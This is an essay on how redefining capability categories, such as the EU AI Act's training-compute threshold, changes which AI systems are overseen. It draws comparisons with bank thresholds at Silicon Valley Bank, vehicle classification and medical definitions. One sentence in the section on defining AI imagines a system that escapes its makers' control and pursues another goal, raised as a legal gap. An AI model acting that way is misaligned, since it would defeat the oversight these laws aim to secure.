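# How redefining capability categories changes which AI systems fall under safety oversight

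## How a legal category decides which AI systems are overseen

Oversight of an AI system means the checks that a law imposes on it or that its maker promises, such as testing, incident reports, audits, licences and limits on release. No government applies these checks to all software. Lawmakers define a category of systems and attach duties to the systems in it. Often this is a capability category, which groups systems by what they can do or by a measurable proxy for it. A rule's scope is the set of systems and companies it applies to. Changing the category changes the scope, even if the systems stay the same.

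Two Chinese language models with similar training compute fall on opposite sides of a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to the upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Huawei's Pangu Ultra and 0.79 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. Epoch AI also tried to infer training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. With Qwen's real figure hidden, this method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above both the threshold and the estimate for Pangu Ultra. Such inferences are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the result doesn't show that Qwen is the stronger model, only that its scores are those of a model near the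 threshold, on one side or the other.

If both companies launched these models in the EU today, each would have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Huawei would also have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents and secure the model against cyberattack. Alibaba would have none of those four duties for Qwen unless the Commission designated the model. Since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's help desk for the Act, officials have been able to enforce the extra duties by demanding information from the providers of the most advanced models, testing those models themselves, fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or having a model withdrawn from the market.

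### From duty to judge

Huawei's obligations for its model depend on four things: the duties (assessing risks, reporting incidents), the category of models they apply to (general-purpose models with systemic risk), the test for belonging to that category (training compute above a threshold), and who applies the test. Huawei applies it first and must notify the Commission, which then applies it too. Changing any of the four changes which systems face which checks.

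Lawmakers can change which AI systems are overseen by changing a duty, without changing any definition. For example, if EU lawmakers extended incident reporting to all general-purpose models, Alibaba would have to report incidents involving Qwen.

The wording of a legal category can leave a gap that a determined party will exploit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terminology, gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, whose drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would carry a nuclear warhead through space along only part of an orbit, which the ban did not cover even though the danger was much the same.

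Whether a model reaches the threshold depends on which computation is counted. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the computation that went into a larger model that writes training text for it. The answer could decide whether a model in Qwen's position falls into the category, since another 0.21 × 10^25 FLOP would bring it to the threshold.

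The EU lets the Commission look beyond the compute threshold when it decides which AI models to oversee. Officials may consider a model's size, training data, test results and number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model that the threshold misses. A provider that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months. Other rules let companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested in 2024, that New York's experience shows this can lead to widespread "null compliance", in which firms file nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether they are breaking the rule or have decided that it does not apply to them.

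### Laws, company levels and loose labels

The consequences of falling within a category depend on who defined it. A definition in a statute determines which systems the law covers, and the agency that enforces the law has no authority over systems outside that definition. If a statute uses a term without defining it, courts in many jurisdictions apply the term's ordinary meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cautions that a judge's ordinary reading of "frontier AI" or "advanced AI" may differ from what specialists mean.

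Several AI developers also publish safety policies with capability levels at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company writes the levels, decides when a model has reached one, and can revise them. Breaking such a promise may not be illegal. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an employee who exposed a developer for releasing a model without following its own safety protocol might have no protection, because many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal acts. A capability level does not create a legal obligation by itself, though a statute or contract can make the company's promise binding.

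A label such as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) has no agreed definition. This becomes a practical problem when someone writes the label into a law or agreement, because only then do duties attach to it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI and concludes that duties tied to a word like AGI will be hard to aim at the right companies. People have also long tended to decide, whenever a machine manages something, that the "real" thing is still to come. The paper still finds these words useful in public debate, because AI companies have announced AGI as their goal and citizens can hold them to account for pursuing it.

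### Sharp lines through gradual risk

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule for giving more scrutiny to whatever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. They concede that thresholds impose a sharp cutoff on risks that mostly vary continuously. A model at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP is not meaningfully more dangerous than one at 0.99 × 10^25.

Laws use thresholds to keep oversight proportionate, because heavy duties cost money and staff, small firms may be unable to bear them, and regulators have limited attention. US banking law, for example, gives the Federal Reserve closer supervision of banks with $250 billion or more in assets. A bank with $249 billion can still be risky, but a fixed threshold lets a company find out in advance which rules it must follow and lets an inspector check.

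The quantity in the rule is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what lawmakers care about. The law firm Steptoe reports that the EU's AI Office (the Commission's unit for the AI Act) considered it unfeasible to list the capabilities a model must have to count as general-purpose, so it used training compute and the kind of output the model produces. Bommasani and colleagues sort the available proxies into four kinds, each with precedents outside AI.

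| What the rule measures | Precedent | When the figure is known | Trouble when applied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (staff, revenue) | Firms with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from US injury records | Before training | Small firms can build powerful models |
| The cost of building (compute, money) | US air-pollution permits start at 100 or 250 tons a year | Roughly, before training | Cost predicts risk poorly |
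| The model (test results) | A US limit on lead in children's products of 100 parts per million | After training | Few tests command trust |
| The impact (number of users) | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Makers of openly downloadable models may not know their users |

Training compute is appealing largely because a developer can estimate it while planning a model, so a rule that uses it can impose duties on the training itself. Test results measure danger more directly, but they arrive after the model exists, too late for a rule about how to handle its training data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law and choosing the measure that fits it. They advise against relying on compute alone and would use it, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

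Proxies also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and had to update the figure six times within a decade because computers kept getting faster. Training compute, however, can fall as well as rise. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, yet did better at useful work such as coding and search. OpenAI had focused on new methods of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a mass of text. Epoch AI roughly estimated that spending $2 million on these methods let $20 million of initial training match what had previously taken $200 million. A compute threshold set between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Epoch AI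 expected the dip to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably needing more compute than either.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. The first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule written for a handful of frontier companies would by then apply far more widely without being amended. The EU's own threshold is under review, and the European Commission (2025) has published six outside studies to inform the review, including ones on measured capabilities and on how many people a model reaches.

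### Catching too much and missing too much

A category is over-inclusive when it covers harmless systems and under-inclusive when it leaves out dangerous ones. Most categories are both. The following example uses ten invented models, with training compute in arbitrary units. It assumes perfect knowledge of which models are dangerous, which no real regulator has ever had.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
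|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Dangerous? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

A threshold of 10 covers five models, F to J. It includes two harmless models, F and H, and misses two dangerous ones, C and E. A threshold of 25 covers only I and J, so it includes no harmless models but misses three dangerous ones, C, E and G. A threshold of 3 covers every dangerous model, along with the harmless D, F and H.

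The thresholds of 25 and 3 each produce three mistakes, so the choice between them depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The high threshold misses three dangerous models, and the low one burdens three harmless ones. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the high threshold's mistakes are ten times as bad in total. If the dangers are mild and the duties would ruin a small developer, the high threshold may be the better choice. Much of the argument over whether to narrow a category is about how to weigh these mistakes, and people who agree on every fact about the models can still disagree about where to draw the line.

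No compute threshold classifies all ten models correctly, because C is dangerous at 4 and H is harmless at 20. Adding a second test could solve this: a regulator would set the threshold at 3, examine the eight models above it, and release D, F and H from oversight. This works only as well as the examination does, and Bommasani and colleagues consider it unsettled which evaluations deserve trust.

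### The trouble with defining AI at all

Lawmakers have struggled to define artificial intelligence itself, the wider category behind these narrower ones. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Paul Weitzel examined one hundred laws, strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two of these documents don't define AI, including the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the first AI safety summit in 2023. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions broad enough to include a dollar-store calculator.

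Legal definitions of AI can cover ordinary software because each part of a typical definition is easy to satisfy. The AI Act covers a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", that "may" adapt after release, and that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. Any amount of autonomy will do, adapting is optional, and almost every program turns input into output. By Weitzel's reading, Microsoft Word qualifies because it guesses how a sentence will end, and so does the game Minecraft. The Act's introductory text is meant to exclude such programs by requiring something beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel calls that phrase incoherent because Alan Turing showed that a machine with a handful of simple operations can carry out any computation. This goes too far, since Turing's result shows only that mathematics supplies no boundary,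 and courts routinely draw workable boundaries without one. Those boundaries will be harder to predict, though, and developers have to decide whether the Act covers their systems before any court has ruled.

Thirty-six of the hundred documents define AI by its resemblance to people, which can include simple systems and exclude powerful ones that are nothing like humans. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, convinced many users that it was intelligent, though it matched keywords to stock replies using a script a page and a half long. Another common definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2019, covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". Weitzel objects that a system that escaped its makers' control and pursued another goal would no longer count as AI under that wording, and so would fall outside the law when the law was most needed. The OECD later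 changed the wording to "explicit or implicit objectives". Weitzel thinks the gap remains, reading "implicit" as implied by what people asked for, but the word could equally cover a goal that a system picked up in training without anyone stating it.

An overly broad definition of AI does limited damage under a tiered law like the EU's AI Act, where Microsoft Word may count as AI but face very few requirements. Breadth is still a problem at the edges of the stricter tiers. For example, the Act treats recruiting software as high-risk, and a program that hires outdoor labourers might use a weather app to estimate how many it needs. Because the Act does not say where one "system" stops and the next begins, the weather app might be subject to the same requirements as the hiring program, which the app's makers may not know exists. Weitzel doubts that any single definition can serve every law and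 would have legislators choose, field by field, which kind of error they prefer. For a law against biased hiring, Weitzel suggests covering only algorithms that use data about people, which would exclude the weather app.

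## Ways to redefine a category, and how to tell a correction from an escape

Even a definition that fits its field, as Weitzel recommends, will need changes as products and evidence change. Some changes correct a line that was in the wrong place, while others let a product leave the rules even though it is as risky as before. The two can look identical on paper because the product itself stays the same in both cases. Banks and carmakers have gone through such redefinitions far more often than AI developers and have left fuller records.

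### Six kinds of redefinition

The simplest way to redefine a category is to change its numerical threshold. In 2018 the US Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. In 2017, by contrast, US heart specialists lowered the reading that counts as high blood pressure, and millions more people met the definition.

Lawmakers and agencies can rewrite a category's legal definition. American fuel-economy rules set one target for cars and an easier one for "light trucks". According to the US Department of Energy, two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles of 6,000 pounds or less stopped counting as light trucks from model year 2011, which moved them into the stricter car category.

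Sometimes people reinterpret a category without changing its words or numbers. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had set a limit on how much value it could lose if interest rates moved. In April 2022, the year before it failed, the bank was over that limit. *Silicon Valley Bank*, a 2023 chapter by Bruce Tuckman from New York University's business school, recounts that managers kept the limit but changed a modelling assumption about the bank's deposits, which lowered the measured risk. An AI developer could do the same wherever a law leaves unclear which computation counts towards a model's training compute.

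Renaming a problem can help an institution avoid consequences that depend on the problem's label. From July 2022, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a period of heavy withdrawals. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse, the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led examiners to demand immediate action. The bank and its supervisors both called it "operational" instead.

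A company can also leave the category alone and change the product, which is avoidance by design. Chrysler flattened the rear floor of a small car and made the back seats removable, so the car counted as a truck under the fuel economy rules. Chemical makers have similarly replaced restricted substances with close relatives that the restrictions don't name.

The last kind of redefinition keeps the category's boundary but changes who decides what falls inside it. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the 2018 law replaced an automatic rule with a judgement by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Self-classification goes further by letting the regulated company decide, as when carmakers assign their own systems a level of driving automation.

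### The bank below the line

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Fed to apply stricter standards to banks with $50 billion or more in assets. These banks had to hold more capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) and more assets they could sell quickly. They also had to undergo regular stress tests and write a plan for their own orderly closure. Size was a proxy for the damage a bank's failure would do to everyone else.

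The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* notes that some observers came to see the post-crisis bank rules as an overcorrection. The law, passed in 2018, freed banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from nearly all the stricter standards. In 2019 the Fed sorted the larger banks into four categories, with the lightest requirements for those just above $100 billion.

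SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, $38 billion below the threshold Congress had set and well above the Fed's. Its deposits came largely from technology firms and mostly exceeded the federal insurance limit. The bank had put the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. It was the third-largest bank failure in US history, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026).

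Fed staff then worked out which requirements SVB would have faced if Congress and the Fed had left the older rules alone.

| Check on SVB | Older rules | Rules in force in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test by supervisors | Every year, first in 2020 | Every two years, first due in 2024 |
| Stress test of capital by the bank itself | Twice a year | None |
| The bank's own test of heavy withdrawals | Monthly | Quarterly |
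| Easily sold assets, as a share of expected withdrawals over 30 bad days | At least 100% | No fixed ratio yet |
| Paper losses on bonds available for sale | Reduced the bank's capital | Left out of its capital |
| Closure plan for the parent company | Yes, from July 2019 | No |

Federal Reserve staff estimated from SVB's filings that the bank's easily sold assets came to about 91% of the older requirement in December 2022, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion. By February 2023 the figure was 83% and the shortfall about $14 billion. Counting the paper losses would have cut the bank's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%.

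The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who underestimated its weaknesses and were slow to force repairs, and lastly looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision. According to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review said tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the review in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that they had the benefit of hindsight and that longer work might lead to other conclusions.

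### Would the older rules have saved it?

Tuckman doubts it and goes through the rules one at a time. SVB could have met the liquidity requirement by swapping about half of its mortgage bonds from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which count at 85% of their value, for long-term US Treasuries, which count in full. That would have raised its liquidity ratio to at least 115% but left it holding long-term bonds that lose value when rates rise. The supervisors' stress test for 2022 assumed a severe recession in which long-term rates fell, whereas rising rates sank the bank. A capital ratio of 10.4% was still comfortably above the required 7%. The bank itself filed a closure plan in December 2022, and its parent company owned little besides the bank.

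The liquidity shortfall also came from a different threshold than the better-known one. Under the older rules, the full 100% requirement applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign business, and SVB had passed the foreign-business threshold in 2020. Other banks above $50 billion in assets had to reach only 70%. SVB's ratio never dropped below 73% in the twelve months that Fed staff examined, so with a little less foreign business it would have met the requirement throughout. The staff acknowledged that SVB might have managed its size and foreign business to stay under the older thresholds.

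Other economists point to the speed of the run. In *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), Christopher Russo, then Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, added the withdrawals of 9 March to those expected on 10 March and got $142 billion. Meeting them would have taken twice the easily sold assets that the older rule required. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, observes that more money left SVB in a day than the liquidity rule assumed would leave in a month, and considers insufficient capital the cause.

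Russo's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes the run would have happened whatever the bank had done earlier. Fed staff thought that stricter requirements might have pushed SVB to raise capital sooner or hold different assets, and that it might then never have had to announce the loss that set off the run. The Roosevelt Institute's *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage for the Silicon Valley Bank Collapse*, which the think tank published within days of the failure, went further and argued that the 2018 law had made the failure more likely. The review conceded that separating causes is hard with a single event. Tarullo reported in 2026 that people still disagreed over whether the capital and liquidity rules should have been stricter.

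### How a number in a statute reached the examiners

The new threshold also affected SVB in a way unrelated to ratios. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications such as the international list of diseases and concluded that they work as infrastructure. A committee makes debatable choices about where to draw the lines between categories. Forms, budgets and job descriptions come to depend on those lines, and people eventually use them without remembering that someone chose where to draw them.

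The $50 billion line also determined which Fed examiners supervised a bank. The Fed divides its examiners into teams by bank size, and in July 2018 it raised the boundary between its regional and large-bank teams from $50 billion to $100 billion to match the new law. By the review's estimate, this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. About eight people supervised the bank while it was in the regional group, and 20 did after it moved up. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

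The delay in giving SVB a larger supervisory team is the best-supported link between the threshold and the bank's failure. A September 2023 report by the Fed's inspector general found that the regional team's approach had not evolved as SVB grew (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The law firm Davis Polk, which is otherwise sceptical of blaming the rule changes, reads the report as faulting them for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The link is still open to doubt, because the larger team found many problems once it took over, and SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Starting three years earlier would have helped only if someone had then made the bank act on the findings.

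### The car that counted as a truck

Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small retro-styled car that went on sale in 2000, shared its underpinnings with the Dodge Neon, an ordinary compact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which ran the fuel-economy programme, accepted it as a truck. CBS News reported that a flattened rear floor and removable rear seats were enough to qualify. *Chrysler plans to get some mileage out of its PT Cruiser* (Maynard, 2000) notes that the Environmental Protection Agency held the same vehicle to passenger-car emissions limits.

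Chrysler gained from the label because NHTSA judged each manufacturer on the average of its whole truck fleet, which had to reach 20.7 miles per gallon. Suppose a manufacturer sells a large truck that gets 18 miles per gallon and a small vehicle that gets 25. If each travels 450 miles, the truck burns 25 gallons and the small vehicle 18. Together they cover 900 miles on 43 gallons, or 20.9 miles per gallon, so the pair passes although the truck alone would fail. If the small vehicle counted as a car, it would fall short of the car standard of 27.5. Counting it as a truck instead raises both averages, as long as the manufacturer's other cars average more than 25, but it doesn't reduce the fuel that any vehicle burns.

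Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told CBS that every PT Cruiser let Chrysler sell one more "giant gas guzzler", which is close to the result from the invented figures. The Subaru Forester, the Lexus RX 300 and the Honda CR-V were also built on car frames but classified as trucks, and most Chevrolet Suburbans were just heavy enough to be exempt from the fuel standards.

Chrysler can be defended. The vehicle met the rule as written, it met car standards for both safety and emissions, and a flat load floor is useful to people who carry things. The journalist Maynard had no doubt that truck status was one of the company's aims, but this was an inference, and a sensible designer might have flattened the floor anyway.

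### Four questions

Four questions help tell a correction from an escape: whether the risk changed, who asked for the new definition, what evidence they gave, and whether anyone can reverse it.

A category should change when the risk changes, or when people learn something new about the risk. Flattening a car's floor doesn't change its fuel consumption, so it shouldn't change the car's category. For banks, the argument for raising the threshold was that $50 billion had been too low from the start, and that a fixed figure catches ever smaller banks as the economy grows. Bankers still make the second point, and according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026), they hope regulators will tie the thresholds to growth. But growth justifies only part of what Congress did. US banking assets rose 37% between 2016 and 2022, and a $50 billion threshold that kept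 pace would have reached about $69 billion.

Asking who wanted the change matters because people describe a thing in whatever way puts it in the category that suits them. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary work in a 1983 paper about how scientists set themselves apart from everyone else. One of his cases, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, stressed the practical usefulness of science when competing with the clergy for public authority and its purity when competing with engineers. In the American bank debate, the dispute was over whether "regional" banks could endanger the whole financial system. A witness told the Senate Banking Committee (2023) that SVB's chief executive had been among those arguing that they could not, and that almost 400 financial institutions had lobbied for the law. In March 2023 the authorities treated SVB's collapse as a danger to the system.

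That doesn't settle the matter, since the companies under a rule often know most about its costs, and two-thirds of the Senate voted for the bank law. But it is a reason to look harder at what they offered in support. Carmakers could leave outsiders even less to examine. In one letter about an unnamed vehicle with removable seats and a flat floor, NHTSA had agreed to describe the design only as much as its answer required, so readers could not tell which company had asked.

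The bank law had fairly good evidence behind it. In 2017 the Treasury's Office of Financial Research scored banks on twelve indicators of the danger they posed to others and found that size was a poor guide for all but the few largest. That is a good reason to stop relying on size, but it supports catching a dangerous small bank as much as releasing a safe one. The Fed's 2019 categories did add other measures, including foreign business and short-term borrowing from financial markets, but none captured SVB's weakness, which was uninsured deposits from customers in one industry who talked to each other. MLex's *US regulators to take on mid-size bank rules after SVB failure* recalled that Lael Brainard, a Fed governor who voted against the 2019 changes, had warned that the failure of a bank with even $100 billion to $250 billion in assets could cost the deposit insurance fund heavily. Chrysler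 needed no evidence about fuel, because the rule depended only on the floor and the seats.

A mistaken change does less harm if it can be undone quickly. NHTSA could rewrite its truck definition without going to Congress, and by March 2003 the government was considering it, according to Work Truck's *Bush Administration Could Redefine 'Car' and 'Light Truck'* (2003). The new definition came in 2006, but it would not have reclassified the PT Cruiser for about five years, as an agency spokesman explained in WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*. Chrysler stopped making the PT Cruiser in 2010, so it was classified as a truck for its entire production run.

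The bank threshold is harder to restore because only Congress can return the automatic line to $50 billion. The Fed kept the power to tighten standards for banks above $100 billion, but it is now moving to loosen them. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, lists Deutsche Bank's US arm and American Express among the main beneficiaries. One earlier requirement may return, as CryptoSlate reports a proposal to make certain large regional banks count their paper losses again.

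By these tests, the PT Cruiser was an escape, though a legal one. The bank law looks more like a correction that went too far. The old threshold was flawed, but Congress and the Fed fixed it by relying on examiners to catch what the rules no longer caught, without checking that the examiners could do so. Tuckman would keep the relief for mid-sized banks but require the Fed to decide at regular intervals whether each one should face the stricter standards. A bank that tripled in size would then get a new decision, and an official would have to sign any decision to exempt it.

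## Medicine: disease thresholds and the definition of a medical device

Doctors and health regulators frequently redraw categories, often with better evidence about risk than Congress had about banks. Some categories are set by diagnostic thresholds, such as the blood pressure reading at which a person is considered to have hypertension (high blood pressure). Others are set by legal definitions, such as that of a "medical device" in the United States. A company that sells a medical device is regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may need its permission before selling it. Products outside the definition don't need that permission.

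Disease thresholds affect which products count as medical devices because the legal definition refers to disease. Under US law, a product is a device if it is intended for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or workings of the body. A committee of heart specialists that redefines hypertension can therefore unintentionally change what information a wristband may display.

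### A lower line for high blood pressure

Doctors write blood pressure as two numbers, the pressure when the heart beats over the pressure when it rests. The 2003 US guideline defined hypertension as a reading of 140/90 or more. In November 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold to 130/80.

Paul Muntner and colleagues applied the old and new definitions of hypertension to the same representative sample of US adults, surveyed between 2011 and 2014. The share with hypertension rose from 31.9% to 45.6%, according to *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults*. The share whom the guidelines advised to take medication rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%, or about one more adult for every seven who gained the diagnosis.

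The gap arose because the 2017 guideline did not recommend drugs for every new patient. It recommended them for those already at high risk of heart disease or stroke, and changes in diet and exercise for most of the others. In banking, by contrast, a single threshold determined a bank's capital rules, its stress tests and even the size of its team of examiners. Redefining a category matters more when more rules and decisions depend on it.

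The new threshold also affected people who already had the diagnosis. Among adults taking blood pressure drugs, 39.0% were above their treatment goal under the old guideline and 53.4% under the new one, which gave many of them a reason to take more medication. *Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA hypertension guidelines on antihypertensive prescribing* reports that in surveys from 2021 to 2023, nearly half of US adults met the 130/80 definition, and fewer than half had their blood pressure adequately controlled.

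### A cancer that lost its name

Doctors have also narrowed disease categories. Pathologists used to class a certain thyroid tumour, confined to its capsule, as a form of papillary thyroid cancer. A group of specialists led by Yuri Nikiforov followed 109 patients with these tumours for between 10 and 26 years. None of the tumours came back or spread, and none of the patients died of them, according to *The Overdiagnosis of Thyroid Micropapillary Carcinoma*. In April 2016 the group published a new name for the tumour, "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. The group left out the word "carcinoma" to spare patients needless treatment and the burden of a cancer diagnosis, as *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm with Papillary-Like Nuclear Features* explains.

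Unlike Silicon Valley Bank, which also renamed a problem, the thyroid specialists had years of follow-up data and published strict conditions for using the new name. *Preoperative prediction of non-invasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features* lists six criteria, which exclude, for example, tumours that have invaded their capsule or a blood vessel and tumours that contain dead tissue. The World Health Organization later adopted the name and classified the tumour as a borderline growth with very low potential to become malignant.

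The benefit was smaller than the group had hoped. Early estimates suggested that about a fifth of papillary thyroid cancers would leave the category, but *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* reports a later meta-analysis that put the share at 9.1%. The share was lower in Asia than in Western countries, apparently more because pathologists judge the same features differently than because the patients differ. The new name can spare a patient further treatment, but pathologists can apply it only after a surgeon has removed the affected half of the thyroid, because a needle biopsy can't show whether the capsule is intact.

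### Who sits on the panel

Companies that treat a disease gain customers when its definition widens, so it matters who writes the definition. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, started from lists of the costliest diseases and best-selling drugs in the United States. For each common condition, they looked for the most recent publication since 2000 in which an expert panel decided how to define or diagnose it. They ended up with 16 publications on 14 conditions, including asthma, depression and type 2 diabetes, and judged whether each panel's changes would increase or reduce the number of patients.

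Ten publications widened the definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels lowered a threshold, and others adopted earlier or more sensitive tests. Some created a category of "pre-disease", such as the "pre-hypertension" that the 2003 blood pressure panel introduced for people whose readings had previously counted as normal. Six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms of their changes, mostly in a sentence or two, and none assessed those harms rigorously.

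On the 14 panels that disclosed their members' interests, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to drug, device or similar companies. Members with ties typically had them to seven companies, and people with ties led 12 of the panels. On the pre-hypertension panel, nine of the 11 members had ties, and three makers of blood pressure drugs (Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis) each had ties to eight members.

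Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't show that the money caused the widening. They had no comparison group of panels without ties. The one panel that narrowed its definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, had ties among 15 of its 17 members. They also mention a study of FDA advisory committees that found no significant correlation between members' financial conflicts and how the committees voted. Because companies seek out leading specialists, a panel of leading specialists will usually have ties whatever it decides.

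*Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (2014) accepts the study's findings but adds that lower thresholds and earlier diagnosis improve health in many cases, for instance by prompting people with hypertension to change their habits or start medication. The missing assessment of harm is the more serious finding, because it is a fault regardless of who paid the panel. A committee that counts the people it will help but not those it will label needlessly has considered only one of the two errors any threshold makes. In 1999, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin calculated that new definitions of high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and overweight would together label 75% of US adults as diseased.

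### Software that Congress took out of the definition

Drug companies benefit when the definition of a disease expands. Makers of health gadgets and medical software benefit from a narrower definition of a medical device, because the FDA can require device makers to submit products for review before sale, follow manufacturing rules and report injuries.

Congress shrank the category in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The act removed from the device definition software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided that it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It also removed some "clinical decision support", meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. To qualify, such software must meet four conditions:

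- It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or continuous streams of measurements from a patient.
- It works with information about a patient or other medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The last condition exempts software because a person checks it, a justification that lawmakers have also used for AI outside medicine. The condition applies only to tools for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that tools for patients or caregivers remain under the agency's device policies if they meet the device definition.

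The FDA explains how it reads these exclusions in guidance documents, which do not bind anyone, including the agency. It also uses guidance to announce "enforcement discretion", which means that a product may legally be a device but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is outside the definition by statute, while a physical product with the same purpose, such as a wristband, relies on the FDA's discretion. Both can be sold without review, but the FDA can end its discretion over the wristband, whereas only Congress can bring the software back under the rules.

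### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new versions of its guidance on wellness products and on decision support without first asking for public comments. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new versions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although neither document mentions AI specifically. The agency reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January.

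| Product | Before January 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a doctor a single recommendation | Device | Still a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Software that predicts a patient's future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device | Still a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
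| The same software, predicting a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Device | Device, and the FDA enforces the rules |
| Software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis | Device | Still a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules if a professional reviews and finalises the draft |
| A wristband that estimates blood pressure for wellness purposes | Device | Can be a wellness product if its readings are validated and it makes no medical claims |

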